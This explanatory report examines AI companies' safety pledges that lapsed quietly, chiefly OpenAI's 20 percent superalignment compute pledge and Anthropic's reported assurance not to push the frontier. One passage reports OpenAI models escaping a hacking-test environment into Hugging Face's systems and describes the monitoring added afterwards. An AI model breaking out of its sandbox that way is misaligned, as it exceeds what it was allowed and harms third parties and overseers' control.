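# AI company safety pledges that lapsed without being formally withdrawn

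## What counts as a lapsed pledge

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made promises about how they will test, secure and report on those models. Some of these pledges appeared in company blog posts, and others came from talks with governments or from joint declarations signed by many companies. They carried no legal penalty when the companies made them. They are separate from safety frameworks, the longer policies in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies publish a new version when they revise a framework, but they have sometimes stopped keeping the looser promises without saying so, leaving outsiders to find out for themselves.

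A small case from copyright rather than safety followed the same pattern. In *Our approach to data and AI* (2024), posted on 7 May, OpenAI said it was building Media Manager, a tool that would let writers, artists and photographers tell the company what they owned and whether it could train models on it. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025," it wrote. On 2 January 2025, the technology news site BGR (2025) reported that the tool had not arrived. A few days later, *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), an article on the photography site PetaPixel, described news of the tool as non-existent and relayed a former employee's remark that it had probably never been a priority. OpenAI had not announced a cancellation or a new date.

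### Lapse, breach, revision, expiry

A pledge lapses when the company stops carrying it out without announcing that the pledge has changed or ended. A pledge that the company never got around to keeping also counts, as with Media Manager. People often say a company "broke its promise" in these cases and in several others, but the other cases leave different evidence and call for different complaints.

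In an open breach, the promise still stands and the company openly acts against it, usually while arguing that the rule did not cover the case. The clearest example is in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher thinks a coding model poses more risk, because it acts more on its own than a chatbot does. Whoever is right, the rule, the score and xAI's explanation are all public, so people can dispute them.

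A formal revision changes the text itself, through an announcement or a published new version, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said in a report on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that it was working on a new version of its safety framework, which it released in April. Fortune (2025) reported that some specialists praised the new version's clearer risk categories, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that have had extra training for a particular use. He said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The change was still a formal revision, and Adler could identify the missing requirement because OpenAI had published both texts. Anthropic also made a formal revision when it removed the pause pledge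 from its framework in February 2026. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, published by Axios, mentions another example, in which companies that once broadly prohibited military work openly changed their policies. A revision is easier to see than a lapse, but it can be a far bigger retreat.

Some pledges also end on their own terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. A company that stopped when such a law took effect would not have broken its pledge. But nobody is responsible for deciding whether a given law covers "the same issues", so a company could believe that its pledge had expired while everyone else believed that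 it was still in force.

A lapse can overlap with a revision or an open breach. A company can let a pledge lapse for a year and then revise the text to match what it is already doing, or openly breach a rule once and then stop mentioning it. How to classify such a case depends on the order of events, which is one reason exact dates matter.

### Five questions to put to a pledge

Most disputes about a particular pledge come down to one or more of these.

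1. Was there a pledge, and in whose words? Some pledges exist as signed text. Others exist only as somebody's account of what an executive said, and then people argue about the account before they get anywhere near the conduct. The words can also turn up in unlikely places. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED into a promise that OpenAI had made in its reports to the US tax authorities: any member of the public could review copies of its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules.

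2. What exactly did it require, and by when? Media Manager was a "goal", which is weaker than a promise, and "by 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended. The news sites took the stricter reading. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team had a gap of the same sort. Quartz relayed one insider's complaint that the company had never made clear whether this meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent in each.

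3. To whom did the company make it? The audience largely decides who will notice a lapse and who is in a position to complain. A promise to photographers leaves a great many people waiting for a tool. A promise in a private conversation leaves one witness, who may prefer not to talk. A government can demand an account of what a company told it, though the officials who took the promise may be out of office by the time it matters.

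4. What evidence shows that the company kept it, or didn't? Fortune (2024) relied on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the safety team for its report that OpenAI never delivered the 20 percent. Wang and colleagues went the other way. They scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments using only what the companies had deliberately published, and ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Each method has a blind spot. Insiders know things that never reach a website, but readers cannot check them, and some insiders have a grievance. Anyone can check a company's own documents, but the company chooses what goes into them.

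5. Did the company ever say that it had changed? On the tax-filing promise OpenAI did, after a fashion. WIRED asked for the records, and OpenAI replied that its policy had changed. That is an admission, but it is hardly an announcement, because it took a reporter's request to bring it out.

The answers sometimes conflict. Media Manager looks like a lapsed pledge on the fourth and fifth questions, since the tool was missing and OpenAI had not said why, but a defender of the company could fairly argue that a "goal" is not binding. Looser wording commits a company to less, which gives companies a reason to write loosely. It also means that a critic who wants to show a lapse has to quote the promise itself rather than a headline about it.

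### Why silence is hard to read

If a company made a promise two years ago and has published nothing about it since, outsiders can't tell whether it is still keeping the promise without reporting it or has stopped.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point only where they found public documents that were good enough to show it met the indicator. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, or that it did the work but did not publish the evidence.

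Companies have some decent reasons for keeping quiet. A company that explains in detail how it protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model) also informs people who want to steal them. A company may also lack the authority to disclose on its own what it has shared with a government or a competitor. In other cases the cause is untidiness. Companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers down, so a researcher can miss evidence that once existed.

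The wording on a company's website doesn't settle whether a pledge has lapsed either. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its site, a finding repeated in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honour them. OpenAI, by contrast, left up its post about Media Manager but did not deliver the tool. Anthropic now maintains a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, with archived copies for earlier half-years. This makes a silent deletion easier to catch, although the page is still the company's own account of its conduct.

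Showing that a pledge lapsed requires either a deadline that passed with no visible result or testimony from someone in a position to know. The company's silence alone is not enough. How easy this evidence is to find depends a good deal on what the company promised.

Compute is about the hardest thing to check. It is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Almost no one outside a company's teams can see how it divides its chips among them. Before Fortune's sources spoke in May 2024, a reader of OpenAI's public statements could not tell whether the safety team was getting its share.

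Pledges to publish safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can look up whether a report came out with the model. These reports, usually called model cards or system cards, describe a model's tests, limits and risks. Anthropic, for example, says its cards include known limitations and the results of safety evaluations. But a report that is missing at release may only be late. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks after releasing the tool. During those weeks, nobody outside the company could tell whether the report was late or had been abandoned.

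Pre-release access falls somewhere in between. It means letting an outside body test a model before the company releases it to customers. OpenAI describes giving outside testers early versions of its models, in some cases with fewer safety measures, so that they could probe the models' underlying capabilities. Two government bodies do much of this testing. The UK government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two tested OpenAI's o1 together. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, they asked the model questions and gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own.

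When a company pledges to give a testing body access to a model, that body always knows whether it received it, but may not say so publicly. A testing body with no legal power to demand a model depends on the company's goodwill to get the next one, and it may well judge that complaining would do it more harm than good.

### The pledges by date

- July 2023: OpenAI promises 20 percent of the compute it has at the time to its superalignment team, whose task is to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people.
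- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies join in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.
- November 2023: the British government announces at its AI summit at Bletchley Park that leading companies will let governments test new models before release. What the companies themselves agreed to is in dispute.
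- Before March 2024, with no firm date: Anthropic reportedly gives private assurances that it will not push the frontier, meaning that it will not release models more capable than the best already available.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. These include, in the summary that OpenAI gave that day, a pledge to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts four later signatories, and twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025.
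- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump, a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same phrase heads CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

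## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for superalignment

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post of 5 July by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike were starting a team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People have since disagreed about how much compute that is, when it was due and who was supposed to get it.

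### What the compute was for

Companies trained the chatbots of 2023 partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. Sutskever and Leike expected this method to fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them, because the judges could no longer tell good work from bad. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, check that they could trust it, and then run it on a very large scale to work on aligning those smarter systems.

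To get that far, the team planned to use AI systems to help people assess other AI systems, and to study whether a model trained on tasks that people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests could detect the misalignment.

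Most of this work improves with more compute, and Leike hoped to "turn compute into alignment". In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, Filan (2023) asked why OpenAI had settled on 20 percent rather than 5 or 80. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined. If the share had been much larger, people could reasonably have asked whether OpenAI would still be able to train leading models. The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. If it managed to build an automated researcher, it would grow mainly by running more copies of it. Because of the pledge, the team could expect to have the compute when it needed it.

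### What the team received

OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left that month, and Leike resigned two days later. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 in all, that it was moving them to other work. Leike then wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

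Leike gave no figures. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation that Fortune published four days after the resignation, reported that Superalignment's regular compute budget was far below 20 percent. OpenAI reassessed its researchers' budgets every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests as well. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

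Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team never got anything close to the promised share, but they disagreed about when the trouble began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the compute problems got worse after this, and some pointed out that the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems existed from the start.

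Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can begin early and get worse. But the dissenting account is more damaging to OpenAI. Refusals that began in November could be blamed on a falling-out between executives, but if they began in July, OpenAI never started to carry out the pledge and the boardroom fight explains little.

Readers can't check what these people said, but the sources had an ordinary reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had been unaware of the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork. Leike had complained about compute under his own name, but he gave no percentage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

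In 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI based on internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, it found that the superalignment team got only around 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew also quoted Altman telling the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing AI from wiping out humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

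The figure fits what Kahn's sources had described, but it does not show whether the 1 to 2 percent was a share of the July 2023 compute or of a total that was still growing. If the percentage counts chips, and the team's old chips were slower than average, its share of actual processing capacity was lower still.

### How much was 20 percent?

The words "secured to date" tie the pledge to a fixed quantity, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike told Filan that this included everything the company had access to at that point "plus everything that we've put in purchase orders for", so it was more than the chips then running.

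One S-year is the use of all of S for one year. If OpenAI owed 20 percent of S in each of the four years, it owed 0.8 S-years in total. If it owed 20 percent of one year's worth, spread evenly over the four years, it owed 5 percent of S a year, or 0.2 S-years in total. The insider who complained that OpenAI had never said which it meant gave Kahn a third possibility, in which OpenAI would provide 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

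These amounts also shrink relative to OpenAI's total compute as the company buys more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the total doubles every year, from S in the first year to 8S in the fourth. The table gives the compute owed under each reading, in S-years. Its top row is the version most people remember, 20 percent of everything OpenAI has.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all OpenAI's compute in year 4 |
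|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the growing total | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 20% |
| 20% of S every year | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| 5% of S every year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 1% of S for three years, then the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 2.1% |

The most generous reading of the pledge implies fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. The announcement's wording rules out the top row, because "to date" can't mean "from now on". Filan asked Leike whether the share would stay at 20 percent as new chips came in. Leike said it depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less, or might need a lot more and have to go back and ask for it.

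By The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent, the team received less compute than an even pace required, whether the pledge meant 5 percent of S a year or 20 percent. When OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, it should have had about 0.042 S-years at the lower rate or 0.167 at the higher one. Using 1 to 2 percent of S for ten months gives between 0.008 and 0.017. The shortfall remains if the 1 to 2 percent is measured against OpenAI's growing total instead of S. Even if that total had nearly doubled by May 2024, 2 percent of it would have been a little under 4 percent of S, which is still below the 5 percent rate.

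One or two percent in the early years is still consistent with reading the pledge as back-loaded, because Kahn's source had imagined just such a schedule.

There is a decent case for starting slowly. A team of 20 or 30 people can't sensibly use a fifth of a large company's chips in its first month, and Leike told Filan that he still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely. If much of S was still on order, OpenAI couldn't have given the team its share of those chips until they arrived. Waiting would also have reduced the share of the company's compute needed to keep the pledge. The table's last row leaves 0.17 S-years for the fourth year, which would be about 2 percent of the company's compute that year, compared with 17 percent in the first year.

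The refused requests count against this defence. According to Kahn's sources, the team asked for more compute for particular projects while its budget was far below the promised level, and it was usually refused. This suggests that it already had uses for the compute. Kahn's sources also did not describe anyone telling the team that its compute would come later, and a back-loaded schedule that the team had never heard of would be hard to distinguish from no schedule.

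### Whose compute was it?

OpenAI's first public reply to Leike didn't address whether the superalignment team had received its 20 percent. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted that they were grateful to him and that the company's safety work had to keep pace with the rising stakes of its models. They wanted the company to put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical work about future ones. Kahn reported that the post favoured "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This can be read as an argument that safety research belongs inside the teams that build the models, not in a separate team with its own reserve of chips.

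In a letter to Altman dated 22 July 2024, US senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

The senators had unintentionally loosened the wording. "Its computing resources" has no date limit, and "AI safety" covers far more than the alignment of superintelligence. They had also asked for a number only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving one. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said yes. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, that it had always intended this for safety efforts across the company and not for one team, and that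 it continued to uphold the commitment. Kwon kept the date limit, but it was easy to miss, and NDTV reported the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years, which a reader would naturally take as the top row of the table.

Altman made the same point in a 1 August post on X, which Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. "As we said last july," he wrote, OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work "across the entire company".

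This wording differed from OpenAI's original pledge in July 2023, which did not say "at least" and covered only compute "secured to date". More importantly, the original pledge dedicated that compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Altman and Kwon both presented the new wording as a reminder of what the company had meant all along, so it was not a formal revision.

OpenAI could fairly count alignment work by other teams toward the pledge, provided that the work was aimed at superintelligence, because the 2023 announcement words the promise in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and added that "we expect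 many teams to contribute". Even Leike, summarising the pledge for Filan, described the compute as going to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

Counting all safety work towards the 20 percent is hard to square with the announcement, which said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Leike told Filan that alignment work for the company's products had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. If all of their computing counts, OpenAI may have been most of the way to keeping its promise when it made it, and the pledge would have added very little. Applying the pledge to work "across the entire company" therefore fits poorly with Leike's description of it as a serious new investment and with OpenAI's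 use of it to recruit.

### The deadline is July 2027

The four years end on 5 July 2027. Until then, a defender of OpenAI can say that the compute is still to come, and on the back-loaded reading nobody can prove otherwise. With 8S of chips in the final year, OpenAI could supply the entire 0.2 S-years by giving all of its computers to alignment research for nine days. The 0.8 version would take about five weeks. Nobody expects this to happen, but OpenAI could still keep the promise until the last few weeks.

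If OpenAI pledged the compute to the superalignment team, as the opening lines of the announcement suggest, it made the pledge impossible to keep by dissolving the team with more than three years left to run. Under the "many teams" wording, the effect of the dissolution is less clear. The researchers went to other parts of OpenAI, the problem they had been working on remained, and the company could have kept funding work on it elsewhere.

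The purpose of the pledge seems a better guide here than its grammar. Leike's strategy needed large amounts of compute at times he couldn't predict, and he valued the pledge as an assurance that the compute would be available. The team could plan around that assurance only while it held. By the time OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and then closed the team, the assurance was worthless, whatever the company might spend on alignment in 2027. So the promise to the Superalignment team had lapsed by May 2024 at the latest, if Kahn's sources are right about the budgets. Only OpenAI can know whether it is keeping the broader promise, to put 20 percent of S into aligning superintelligence by whatever route.

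In September 2026 the announcement of the promise was still on OpenAI's website in its original wording. It had no note saying that the team had closed or that the company now understood the commitment differently.

OpenAI at first replaced the Superalignment team mostly with oversight. Fortune (2024) reported on 28 May that OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after dissolving the team and folding its members into broader research. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the board. Altman sat on it, which drew complaints that the company was policing itself. In September OpenAI removed him and put the committee under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.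 This gave it real authority over releases, but reviewing models is a different job from safety research, which needs chips to run experiments. Tech Brew wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had by then closed most of its safety teams.

The Superalignment team also came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who had worked on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Piedmont Exedra reported that she described the Superalignment team as one of the groups OpenAI had in 2024 for keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman on 18 May, within two hours of starting deliberations,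 according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's claim was about the company's mission as a whole, and OpenAI could defeat it whether or not one research team had received the computing power it was promised. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against Kahn's account.

### A different 20 percent

In August 2026 OpenAI attached another 20 percent figure to safety, which is easy to confuse with its superalignment pledge. The month before, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*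 that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

This overhead applies to only some of the company's work, so converting it to a share of all OpenAI's compute requires knowing how much of that work the system monitors. If the monitored work uses a tenth of the company's compute before the overhead is added, monitoring takes up about 2 percent of the new total. If OpenAI monitored everything, it would take up about 17 percent, since 0.2 is a sixth of 1.2. Altman's company-wide definition would presumably let OpenAI count all of this towards the pledge. Under the 2023 wording, the company would have to argue that monitoring today's models is part of learning to align superintelligence. That argument has some merit, because the original plan included using AI to oversee AI, but OpenAI would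 still have to say how much of the monitoring compute it was counting.

OpenAI's chief scientist has come closest to describing its current alignment effort in *An Alien Mind*, an essay posted on the company's site in September (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki writes that "we invest heavily" in several approaches to alignment, but doesn't give a share of compute. Pachocki also writes that one of OpenAI's priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem, which is close to what Sutskever and Leike set out to do in 2023.

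Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress", which would complicate any attempt to publish the share of compute used for safety. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which OpenAI reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of bad intentions. This became possible only because the company had trained models that reason in this way, and it is unclear whether the chips used to train them should count as safety compute. An automated researcher raises the same problem on a larger scale, because OpenAI could use it both to work on alignment and to make models more capable on the same day.

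Outsiders would learn very little from a percentage without a rule for such cases. OpenAI earned the top score in Wang and colleagues' review of the White House commitments without having to settle these questions. To show that it had kept the 2023 pledge, OpenAI would need to state the size of S, list the projects it was counting and say how much compute each had used. This should not require new record-keeping, because OpenAI was already setting its researchers' compute budgets every quarter when Leike's team was asking for more.

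## Anthropic's reported assurances that it would not push the frontier

Nobody has produced a published promise by Anthropic to hold back its most capable models, whereas OpenAI put its compute pledge in writing. The claim that Anthropic gave any such assurance rests mainly on what a few people remember hearing from Dario Amodei, its chief executive. The dispute became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the new model outperformed its competitors.

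### What Anthropic said in public

In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast interview from March 2022, Dario Amodei said Anthropic should avoid "racing ahead" and should not build models much larger than its rivals'. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in the same interview that Anthropic was concentrating on research for now but could choose to sell products later.

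Critics most often quote Anthropic's statement in its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The statement is narrower in context, where it explains why Anthropic generally did not publish research that makes AI systems better at every sort of task. A company can keep its methods secret for that reason and still sell the resulting models.

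The next lines come closer to a release policy. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Holding Claude back was real restraint, and it let OpenAI's ChatGPT reach the public first. But Anthropic called the gap "smaller", not closed, so it apparently did not wait for a rival to catch up completely.

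In the same essay, Anthropic argued for building frontier models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It said it had to make every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but could not let caution leave safety researchers far behind. It planned to make "externally legible commitments" in the near future about the safety standards it would have to meet before developing more capable models. Anthropic did not mention any existing commitment to stay behind its rivals, though it would have had an obvious reason to do so here if it had made one.

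In August 2023, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that followed ChatGPT, but that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". None of these statements is a promise to stay behind the leaders, though a listener who hoped for one could easily have interpreted them that way.

### What people say they were told in private

The most detailed first-hand account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Gwern described the conversation in the comments on *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a March 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but "would only release access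 to second-best models". As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would wait for another company to release something better and then catch up, which would keep it competitive without driving the race.

Gwern added that Anthropic had acted consistently with this policy. Claude 2, released in 2023, could handle much longer texts than other good models but was substantially weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

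Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, had also spoken to Amodei. His original post about the conversation is no longer up, so his account survives only in other people's quotations. Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that Amodei had given Moskovitz the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The quotation does not include the date of the conversation, so it is unclear whether they spoke before September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that sets different conditions for releasing models.

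Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, also quoted Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, as saying the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". Hatfield-Dodds could describe the company's aims first-hand, but this statement gave no assurance about what the company would release.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, gave a contrary first-hand account. Before joining, he had tried to understand the company's strategy and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He wrote in the Claude 3 thread that Anthropic meant to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. In the comments on a later LessWrong post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, he said he had talked regularly to many senior staff and none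 had mentioned such a commitment. He remembered hearing of it only once before Claude 3, from someone outside the company who had heard it from another outsider.

### The release of Claude 3

Anthropic announced that Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks" and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It said it worked at the frontier on the hypothesis that this was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society.

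The lead was less clear than the announcement suggested. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* notes that nearly all the comparisons were with the original GPT-4 from March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo, released later that year, beat Opus on every benchmark on which both had been tested. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4. A commenter who tested Opus and GPT-4 Turbo on 267 New York Times word puzzles also found GPT-4 Turbo ahead, by 31.0 to 27.3.

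Others were more impressed. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison called it "a really big deal" that Opus consistently beat GPT-4 on self-reported scores, because no other model had done so in over a year. Later that month, Opus took first place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Versions of GPT-4 had held the top spot since about May 2023, according to Slashdot's *Claude 3 Surpasses GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena For the First Time*.

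Critics on LessWrong argued that either Opus was not the best model and Anthropic's advertising was misleading, or it was the best and Anthropic had done what people thought it had promised not to do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* that the marketing directly contradicted an explicit commitment to Moskovitz and others. Another commenter replied that marketing departments exaggerate and often don't speak for a company's leaders. Habryka answered that holding an organisation to account seems doomed if nobody can use its public statements as evidence.

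Hubinger thought an "honest miscommunication" had grown as people repeated it. That could explain how a rumour spread through the AI safety community, but not what Gwern and Moskovitz believed. Both had spoken to Amodei directly, so any miscommunication in their cases happened in those conversations.

### Three things the assurance could have covered

"Not pushing the frontier" can mean never releasing the best model, never training it, or not accelerating the race between companies. People in the dispute often switched between these meanings without noticing.

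A promise never to train the best model is the easiest to rule out, since none of the named witnesses reports one. Gwern says Amodei expected Anthropic to train models at or beyond the frontier, and Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it had trained Claude before any model as good was public.

A promise about releases fits Gwern's and Moskovitz's accounts much better, but the two accounts differ in what they allow. In Gwern's, Anthropic could sell only second-best models, so any release that beat everyone else's would break the promise. If Chatbot Arena is a fair measure, Anthropic had done that by the end of March 2024. In Moskovitz's, the word "meaningfully" leaves room for a small lead over a model that was already a year old. Claude 3 may have stayed within that limit, which would also answer the critics' dilemma, because Opus could have been the best model at some tasks without moving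 the frontier very far.

A promise not to accelerate the race is closest to Anthropic's public language and the hardest to test, because it depends on what rivals would have done otherwise. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that Claude 3 may even have slowed OpenAI down, because when several companies have comparable products, investors divide their money among them and expect lower profits from each. Critics in the Claude 3 thread doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. Keeping a model private may not prevent acceleration either, since employees can talk about their work at parties or take their knowledge to another company, as *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative* notes.

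### The case for a broken promise, and the case against

Two people who spoke separately with Amodei came away with similar beliefs, and Anthropic's releases were consistent with those beliefs for well over a year. Anthropic also stood to gain, because engineers who worry about AI are more willing to work for a company they think is staying out of the race. Some people in that community also gave Anthropic support they might otherwise have withheld. After the release, Gwern said that people would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while. If Anthropic's leaders knew that people believed the assurance, they could easily have corrected them.

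Anthropic had said publicly that it needed frontier models, and its plans for investors suggested that it would not be content with second place. In a leaked pitch deck, quoted in the Claude 3 thread, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics took this as evidence that Amodei had told investors something different from what he told Moskovitz.

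Gwern saw no contradiction, because Anthropic could train models that put it out of reach of new competitors while releasing only the second-best product. If Anthropic and one other company held the top two places, each with improvements in reserve, few newcomers would try to compete. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion on a model, and the leaders could then cut their prices or release their improvements. The strategy is coherent, but Anthropic would have had to persuade investors to put in billions while it promised never to sell the better product.

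Defenders also pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Hubinger said it had made a loosely defined strategy explicit: Anthropic would develop and release models only within the policy's safety limits. Gwern, too, concluded that it would have been wise to read the policy more carefully.

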